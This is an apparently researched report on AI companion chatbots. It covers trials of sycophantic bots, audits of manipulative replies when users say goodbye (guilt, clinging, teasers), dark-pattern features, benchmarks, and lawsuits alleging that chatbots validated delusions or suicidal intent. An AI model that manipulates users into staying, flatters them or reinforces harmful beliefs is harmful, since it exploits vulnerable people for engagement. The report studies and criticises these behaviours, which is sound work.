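
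### How large the effects are

Most of the effects in these trials are small. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, a randomly chosen person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of chatbot made no difference. Few people would notice a change of that size in themselves, but it could still add up across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts and people keep using the chatbot.

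Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the effect was large for lonely people even though the average was small, and found that their main results were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. But a trial of volunteers who talk for a few minutes a day is not well suited to finding rare, severe harm, and heavy users of companion apps may talk for hours. The trials could also overstate the effect on ordinary users, because some participants would have given up a chatbot they disliked if nobody had been paying them to continue.

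These trials lasted only weeks. For longer periods, researchers have had to rely on correlations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, followed Character.AI users for about a year, but almost two-thirds of them dropped out.

### Is it manipulation?

Lower satisfaction with friends may be a harm, but it is not in itself manipulation. A good holiday can make ordinary life seem dull without the hotel having manipulated its guests. Dependence isn't enough to show manipulation either, since people also come to rely on good doctors and old friends.

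Whether the sycophantic chatbot manipulated people depends more on how it influenced them than on the effects. It agreed with them whether or not they were right, so on Klenk's account it was manipulative from the first conversation, even if nobody's satisfaction ever fell. Susser and colleagues would look for someone who intended to exploit a weakness, and the chatbot was not instructed to make friends seem disappointing. The measured loss of satisfaction is evidence of harm, one of Carroll and colleagues' four marks of manipulation, but not of intent.

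The split between liking and wanting comes closer to Noggle's account, since a growing wish for something that pleases and understands you less each week could fall short of the standards for a desire. But the ratings can't distinguish that case from one in which a participant was sad on the last day because she had enjoyed the conversations, and there was nothing wrong with her desire.

The trials bear most directly on the fourth link in the argument for drift, that behaviour which earns good reactions is sometimes not good for the user. People preferred friendly and agreeable chatbots, but these brought either no lasting benefit or a small loss. Neither trial shows a system drifting towards these behaviours by itself, because the chatbots did not learn from the participants. Kirk's team set how friendly their chatbots were in advance, and Ibrahim and colleagues instructed theirs to agree.

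The trials also do not show whether users would accept the influence if they understood it. The people who picked the sycophantic chatbot did not know that it might make their friends seem less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether a warning would change such choices. Kirk's team have also collected evidence that could answer a more direct question, whether people who are more attached to an AI are also easier for it to persuade. Each week, their chatbot discussed with participants whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They are keeping those results for a separate paper.

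## What companion apps do when users try to leave: evidence from audits

In those trials, researchers decided how the chatbots behaved. Other researchers have audited commercial companion apps by using them as a customer would and recording what happens. Goodbyes are especially informative because they make clear what the user wants, which a long session does not. A reply that keeps someone talking after "I'm heading off now" works against that wish.

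### A thousand goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes research by De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp on how companion apps respond to a goodbye. In their audit, a language model played the user, making small talk until the companion had replied four times and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the next reply, and did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of them independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

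When users tried to leave, the rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. A sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support mental health, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. The examples below come mostly from Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

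| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Acting hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Holding the user back | Grabbing the user's arm and saying "No, you're not going" | 13% |
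| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous subject | 3% |

The most common tactic is also the mildest, since many people say "leaving already?" to a guest without manipulating anyone. Even excluding every reply that used it, at least 246 of the 1,000 goodbyes on the first five apps drew one of the other tactics. The chatbot's question about Ruth's sister, just after Ruth said she ought to go to bed, would probably count as pressing for an answer or ignoring the goodbye.

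Some of the replies may have been part of a story. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen, so the rates depend partly on which characters are popular on each app. Someone who chooses to talk to a jealous vampire may expect it to try to stop them from leaving, and might not object if they wanted that kind of drama.

Most sessions also end without a goodbye. According to the Harvard Gazette, about 11% to 20% of users said one explicitly, depending on the data, though on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. If both sets of figures hold in ordinary use, the app would respond manipulatively to a goodbye in roughly 4% to 7% of sessions. For someone who opens an app several times a day, that could still mean one or two such responses a week.

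### Which replies keep people talking

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested the tactics in three experiments with almost 3,500 American adults (they give 3,300 in their summary). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, leaving out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

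In the last experiment, a separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something missed | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
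| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggesting it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Acting hurt | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The widely quoted finding that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to fourteenfold comes from the tactic of hinting at something more to say: "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The ratio is so high mainly because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost no messages. Compared with them, people who got the hint sent between three and four more messages and stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

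The neutral farewell wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which gave them little to reply to. An innocent question, such as whether the user was nervous about tomorrow's interview, might also have drawn a few replies, but the researchers did not test one. Part of the effect may therefore come from giving users something to answer rather than from manipulation.

Enjoyment did not seem to be what kept people chatting. The researchers asked participants about enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger went with more messages and more words but not with more time, which suggests brief retorts. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, perhaps because people felt little obligation to a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. Participants rated these feelings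 only after they had finished chatting, so what happened in the meantime may have affected their answers.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about enjoyment. It compared the hint with a neutral farewell after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but made no detectable difference to enjoyment. The hint worked equally well after short and long conversations, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the app.

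Many people kept writing because they were trying to leave politely. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment that continued after a manipulative farewell. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they softened their goodbye as they might with a human. One person answered the chatbot's pleas with "You take care of yourself too". If a company counted these messages as engagement, its figures would include people's attempts to leave.

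### The price of clinging

The cruder tactics could drive customers away. People who read a reply in which the app acted hurt or held the user back were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. They also rated the company's liability for the reply at about 76 out of 100, compared with 58 after the neutral farewell. The hint did not detectably worsen any of these measures, even though people rated it more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

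That comparison may make the hint look slightly better than it is, because the neutral farewell in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which some participants may have disliked. Participants were also judging an app they had never used, and a devoted user might find a clingy companion endearing.

If the results carry over to real apps, customers' irritation will discourage companies from the most blatant tactics but not from the most effective one. De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so suspicion protects them somewhat. Interviewed for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas called tactics that people don't recognise as manipulative "particularly pernicious" and suggested that regulators define which of them are acceptable.

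None of the experiments lasted longer than one sitting, so we don't know whether these tactics make people use an app more over a month. Chai's own test gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the label that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back on day 30.

### Written, copied or selected

A reply such as "You're leaving already?" could have got into an app in at least three ways. Designers may have written the character to be clingy. The model may have learned the line from novels and everyday conversation. Or training and product tests may have kept such replies because users who saw them stayed longer, which would be drift if nobody chose that result. De Freitas and his co-authors do not settle which explanation is right.

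The audit makes it unlikely that the apps had adapted their tactics to individual users, because the researchers started each conversation afresh and said goodbye after a few minutes. If the tactics came from drift, most of it must have happened earlier, when companies trained their models or chose between versions.

The mix of tactics is weak evidence against strong selection. An app selected for messages sent after a goodbye should mostly hint at something the user will miss, because that tactic worked best in the experiment and annoyed people least. Yet such hints made up only about 6% of all replies on the five apps, and the most common tactic was one of the least effective. The mix looks more like the result of a model copying how people say goodbye. But companies may select for something else, such as subscriptions, and regular users may react differently from paid participants.

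Chai had the lowest rate of the five, which also fits poorly with selection, because its published training method should have penalised gracious farewells. But the method dates from 2023, and the company has probably changed its models since. The model may also have learned little about goodbyes from the label, if most people who say they are leaving go regardless of the chatbot's reply.

Alternatively, the audit may not have captured what Chai's customers see. The researchers reached Chai and Flourish through programming interfaces, which let software send messages directly, and used the ordinary apps for the other four. Chai and Flourish also had the lowest rates. If Chai's interface skipped a step that the app uses to choose replies, the audit would have missed that step's effect.

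An investigator with access to a company's records could probably find the cause of these replies. They could read the instructions given to each character, send the same goodbyes to the model from before and after engagement training, and check whether versions with clingier replies had been chosen in any A/B tests. On Klenk's account, the results would also help to show whether the function of the replies was to keep people talking.

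### Features that somebody built

Companion apps also try to keep users through features that could not have come from a language model alone. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They followed a script that included buying and cancelling a subscription, and two researchers reviewed the recordings for each app. They counted 276 instances of dark patterns and disagreed about 23.

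Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day and tracked the "relationship" with a character in levels that unlocked new features. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Daily rewards have to be programmed, whereas a model can produce a needy sentence that nobody planned. Some of these companies were therefore deliberately trying to bring users back, and some of what makes the apps hard to leave can be explained without drift. This doesn't prove that the same companies scripted their characters' farewells.

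Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied that it would "miss you deeply". Replika and Linky asked why, as many companies do when a customer cancels. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful and then walked away, while Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. Because each app received only one such message, the replies show what a new user might see but not how often it happens.

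*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. They include sycophancy, making users feel guilty, pretending to have feelings, and tailoring emotional appeals to what a user has disclosed. The researchers drew up the list from earlier work on websites, games and other technology, then looked for examples, so it covers possible patterns and doesn't measure how common they are. They had no evidence, for instance, that companies time advertisements to moments when a user is vulnerable.

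Joshi and colleagues accept that a chatbot can produce dark patterns without its designers intending to deceive anyone, but they argue that differences between products show how much design choices matter. Some of their examples are clearly part of the interface. The companion app Cute AI, for example, begs users to stay and, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, offers two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

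A feature meant to help people stop can also steer them towards continuing. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests taking a break. The button for continuing is large, black and labelled "keep chatting". The other option is plain text that reads "This was helpful", which doesn't make clear that it ends the session.

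General-purpose chatbots also often end their answers with a question, a suggested next step or a teaser. Michal Luria, one of the report's researchers, told 404 Media that these follow-ups take the place of social media's infinite scroll. They can help a user plan a holiday, but are less useful when the user has just said she ought to go to bed.

### Tests of the models

Audits of apps are slow, so researchers also use benchmarks, which put the same prompts to many models and score the replies. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta for six kinds of dark pattern. Each model answered 660 prompts, and other models judged the answers. On average, dark patterns appeared in 48% of exchanges. In the user retention category, which covers attempts to befriend the user, the rate reached 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. All 14 models date from 2024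 or earlier, so these figures describe an older generation.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested four models, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, with 368 prompts based on psychological theory and users' own accounts. They classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all four models. Fewer reinforcing replies are not always better, because a cold reply can also fail someone. Kaffee and colleagues say users need both emotional support and appropriate boundaries.

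The original INTIMA test relied on one AI judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses three, and applies INTIMA's measures, including one for retention, to conversations in which simulated users disclose personal matters. Each judge gave a different answer in only about 1.6% of cases. That makes the scores more consistent, but AI judges could still all make the same mistake, such as reading a warm attempt to keep the user talking as kindness.

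Chatbots differ in how they respond to distress even before a user tries to leave. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. All three mostly gave practical support when users asked for help. When users expressed distress, GPT-4.1 divided its replies between advice and questions, Character.AI had no dominant response, and Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Counsellors also ask such questions, but a model trained to prolong conversations would ask them as well.

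*CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests companions over several turns, includes a conversation in which a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did not try to stop the user from leaving. One conversation doesn't show how often the model does this. Sending the same 200 goodbyes to today's apps would be more useful, because a model that behaves well on its own may behave differently when a company tells it to play a possessive partner.

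### Letting people go

Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so its true rate in that test was probably below 2%. It appears to be the app that reduced students' loneliness in Cachia and colleagues' trial. Together, these results suggest that an app can support people without manipulating them into staying.

Flourish is only one product, so its results don't show that every companion app could do the same and stay in business. People may come to Flourish for a short exercise and expect it to end, whereas people come to Replika for company. The comparison also doesn't isolate the reason for the difference, because Flourish has a different purpose from the other five apps and probably different instructions, users and sources of income.

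A chatbot can be friendly and still let someone leave. In the first experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, the neutral farewell was friendly, and people who received it left after an average of 16 seconds. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, recommends "ease of exit", which includes letting conversations end naturally and giving users clear ways to delete memories or leave without guilt.

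Joshi and colleagues similarly advise companies not to use simulated distress or guilt as a default response to a goodbye. They also suggest letting users report a chatbot that keeps resisting their attempts to leave, and offering a version without the social and emotional layer, perhaps as the default. Some users would presumably still choose to turn that layer on.

Ending a long relationship with a companion calls for more care than ending a session. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how people in online communities describe losing a companion. Those who ended the relationship themselves and knew it was final found closure more easily. Those who blamed the company for a change and thought it could be reversed often got stuck trying to restore what they had lost. Companies would therefore probably help users more by stating plainly on the cancellation page what will be deleted and when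 than by having the character send a last message asking them to reconsider.

A chatbot also shouldn't accept a goodbye that signals danger. The suicidal user in the Reddit screenshots needed a reply that kept them talking and directed them to help. Before each release, a company could send the new version a few hundred ordinary goodbyes and some that signal danger, then check that it accepts only the ordinary ones.

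## What users and case reports say

The audits of companion apps recorded how chatbots reply to pretend customers. People who have used chatbots for months can say why they stay, whether they feel steered and what happened when they tried to stop. Their accounts can show how a chatbot helps or harms someone, but not how often, because people are more likely to write a post or hire a lawyer when something unusual has happened to them. Surveys avoid some of this problem, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in their results.

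### Companionship and well-being

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and sense of belonging. They also reported how intensely they used chatbots, how willing they were to tell chatbots personal things, and how many people they were close to. A subset of 237 also shared their chats, which contained about 465,000 messages.

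The number of companionship users depends on how one counts them. Only 12% of participants picked companionship from a list as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot they used most. Among those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role play, so the 93% probably includes people who were only writing a love story.

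People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than people who used chatbots just as intensely for other purposes. The gap was about as wide as the one between single people and everyone else in the survey. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, well-being was lower still if they confided a lot in their chatbots. Across the whole sample, confiding went with slightly higher well-being, if anything. The finding about confiding is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbot.

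Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why intense companionship use was associated with lower well-being. Heavy users may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, or unhappy people may be more likely both to want an AI companion and to use it heavily. The second explanation is quite plausible for confiding too, because 61% of the conversations where people disclosed most involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user, whose unhappiness plainly began long before the chatbot, recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

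Stanford HAI also says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with few close friends or relatives, but the paper's figures link intense use to higher well-being overall. The link was more than twice as strong for people with small social networks (one standard deviation below average) as for people with large ones (one above). These results don't support a warning aimed at isolated people who use chatbots a lot. They aren't good evidence of benefit either, because the questions about intensity partly measure enthusiasm, such as pride in using chatbots, and the link disappeared in the analysis based on people's chats. The study suggests that companionship from a chatbot doesn't make up for a lack of friends, because well-being was lower for people with small networks whether or not they used chatbots mainly for companionship.

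Surveying the same people twice gives a better idea of whether distress or dependence on AI came first. Shunsen Huang and colleagues did this with 3,843 adolescents, whose average age was 13, in *AI Technology Panic* (2024). Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. Distressed adolescents seemed to become dependent partly because they turned to AI for escape or company.

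This counts against the simple claim that chatbots make teenagers miserable, though two surveys could miss a harm that builds up slowly, and the survey questions were about AI in general, not companion apps. It also raises a concern about training. If distressed people use chatbots more, they supply more of the feedback, so the replies that appeal to them would influence the model more than their numbers would suggest.

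### People who say they can't stop

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about chatbot use that people found addictive. The "genie" in the title refers to how these people could get exactly what they wanted from a chatbot with very little effort, which kept them coming back. Some escaped into role play, some treated the chatbot as a friend or partner, and others fell into what the researchers call "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the appeal is finding things out. Several cases involved sexual content.

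Compulsive use is not in itself evidence of manipulation, because a chatbot that plays along with any story could keep someone up all night without guilt trips, teasers or a hidden purpose. But some products do add pressure. In 2025, Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". The warning was part of the app's interface, not a chatbot's reply, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it, which makes drift a poor explanation.

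Teenagers describe a similar mixture of comfort and trouble. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The posters said that AI companions had comforted them and let them explore who they were or rehearse difficult conversations. They also described neglecting schoolwork and friends. They felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial, which is one more reason to doubt that labelling a chatbot as AI protects people much.

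Some of the teenagers also complained that a companion kept turning romantic or sexual when they didn't want it to. As with clingy farewells, the cause could be training on users' reactions, romantic fiction in the training data or the character's instructions, and we can't tell which from the posts.

The posts also don't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for posts by keyword and gave extra weight to those that combined attachment with distress or social problems, so the share of unhappy posts would mostly reflect how they were selected. The age estimates are uncertain too, although in a test on 1,000 posts the model was correct for about 95% of those it labelled as teenage.

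### Addiction and attachment

Shen and colleagues present their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. They acknowledge critics who reviewed earlier studies and found too little evidence that chatbot use has serious consequences or stops people from functioning. Both sides have a point, because they require different evidence before calling something an addiction.

The Reddit accounts contain signs that researchers associate with behavioural addictions, such as conflict with the rest of life and relapse after trying to quit, and these are enough to take the writers' difficulties seriously. But Shen and colleagues found the accounts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the writers were bound to describe themselves in those terms. Nobody examined the writers, and few Reddit posts contain enough information to apply criteria like those for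 internet gaming disorder in the American psychiatric manual, which require at least five of nine signs within 12 months.

The accounts also may not all describe the same condition. Someone who spends every night on sexual role play may have more in common with a compulsive user of pornography than with a lonely person who can't stop talking to an AI friend. Shen and colleagues found that different remedies seemed to suit different people. Replacing the chatbot with something else, for example, may work better for role players.

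"Attachment" is a disputed word as well. In everyday speech it means fondness, but psychologists usually mean a bond with someone a person turns to when frightened, feels safer with and misses badly when they are apart. In forum posts, people describe seeking comfort from chatbots and grieving for them, which fits part of this definition. These posts can't show whether a chatbot gives anyone the lasting security that a parent or partner can. Some researchers prefer to call these relationships parasocial, like a fan's one-sided bond with a television character. Others object that chatbots, unlike television characters, reply to the user and can remember earlier conversations.

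These disputes matter a good deal for treatment but less for judging whether a company is manipulating users, because it can exploit someone who meets no clinical definition of addiction.

### Do users sense an agenda?

If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue, it matters whether users can tell that a chatbot is steering them. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to a companion chatbot called Day for a month. Participants did not know at first that Day had goals for its conversations. In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed participants those goals and the profiles the system had built of them.

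Participants easily sensed many of Day's attempts to steer the conversation, though they found them harder to explain. When Day kept pressing them for more detail about how something had made them feel, they were more inclined to believe it had intentions, and some felt pushed. When it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject, they thought it was taking over the conversation. One woman said it had "a mind of its own".

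Learning about the goals gave some participants a greater sense of control. Others were disenchanted, as though they had seen a puppet's strings. Susser and colleagues expect a similar reaction from people who discover that someone has manipulated them, though an audience can be just as disappointed to learn how a magic trick works. Participants spent an average of only about three and a half hours with Day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

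Yun and colleagues recommend that chatbots disclose their aims, memory and limits when a user asks. That would work well for a system like Day, which had written instructions that the researchers could show people, but less well for drift. If Ruth asked her chatbot why it had brought up her sister just as she was going to bed, there might be no instruction to disclose, only a behaviour that training had made more common. Any explanation the model offered might be as unreliable as the private notes in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

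### When a model disappears

Many people value these relationships and have fought to keep them. In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role play. Users complained that partners they had known for years had suddenly become cold, and the company restored the feature for existing customers the following month. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Users objected again, on a smaller scale, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, but the company did not reverse its decision.

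Nobody should dismiss the protests as confusion about what a chatbot is. They show that the bonds mattered to these users, but not whether the bonds were good for them. Someone might defend a friendship that got them through a divorce in much the same way as a habit that had made them lose their other friends.

Users' reactions can also determine which behaviour survives by influencing which models a company keeps available. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after hearing from the people who missed it most. People who had stopped using it because it flattered them too much had no reason to ask for it back. No training was involved, but the effect was similar to the selection between versions that Krueger and colleagues studied.

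Losing access to a chatbot can also put people at risk. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even lawyers for families suing the company worried about suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent.

### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had exchanged sexualised messages with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, the chatbot told him in their last conversation to "come home" to it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health.

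Character.AI argued that its characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground, but no court went on to decide whether the company was liable. In January 2026, Garcia reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The filings contain no admission of liability and don't disclose the terms.

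A settlement may be the best outcome for a grieving family, but it makes the cause harder to establish. At a trial, the company might have had to explain how it trained the character's model and what it knew about users who became attached.

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid.

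According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for Character.ai. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The new owner would receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not those of users under 18. This would spare adult users the sudden loss that followed other withdrawals, but a company they never chose would hold everything they had confided to their characters.

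### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and presented itself as understanding him better than his brother did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also claim OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

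OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Both sides could be right about what the chats contain. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still write other messages that draw someone away from their family. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to say what caused a death, but the chatbot may still have made things worse. A bad reply is also most dangerous for users who have such thoughts.

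Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, the best-known example of drift, so that update can't have contributed to his death, although OpenAI had also trained the earlier version on users' choices. His parents later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards to keep people engaged. If they could prove that, the problem would be a business decision rather than drift.

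In February 2026 a California court grouped the case with eleven similar suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the shared allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion by the plaintiffs that describes eight of the cases. Five involve deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, the oldest aged 48, so age limits would not have protected them.

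One of these adults was Zane Shamblin, who was 23. Early one morning he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the chatbot's reply, which called him "brother" and told him to "rest easy". The alleged failure here was an affectionate reply that accepted his goodbye, whereas most criticism of chatbots' goodbyes has been aimed at companion apps that discourage users from leaving. The reply also matched the tone of a farewell, as one would expect from a system that mirrors its user too closely.

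A verdict probably won't come soon. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. So far, the public has mostly seen passages that lawyers selected to support their case. If the suits go ahead, OpenAI may have to produce fuller chat records and documents about its training and product tests.

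### Delusions in long conversations

Some of the lawsuits describe the kind of spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. One lawsuit claims that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Another claims that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on overlap with the state proceedings, not on whether the claims are true.

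Doctors' reports are more useful than complaints in some ways, because the writers aren't trying to win damages and usually describe the patient's other risks. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Joseph Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chats and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Her delusions went away after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication.

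She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The delusions came back three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots intensively, so the relapse doesn't show the cause any more clearly than the first episode did. The report is good evidence that a chatbot took part in building a delusion, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

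Many cases like this will also occur by coincidence. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. If ChatGPT's 500 million or so weekly users in early 2025 were typical, around 125,000 of them would develop one within a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would talk to it about their beliefs, and some would keep chats that look alarming afterwards. A few dozen published cases therefore can't establish whether chatbots are raising the rate of psychosis.

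The chats themselves may be more informative than the number of cases. The doctors' account of their patient fits a pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's conversations, in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs. Among people who had long conversations with a chatbot, researchers could compare those whose delusions grew with similar people whose delusions didn't, and check whether the chatbot had agreed more often with the first group before their beliefs became fixed. They would need complete chats and medical records, which few patients have given and no company has published.
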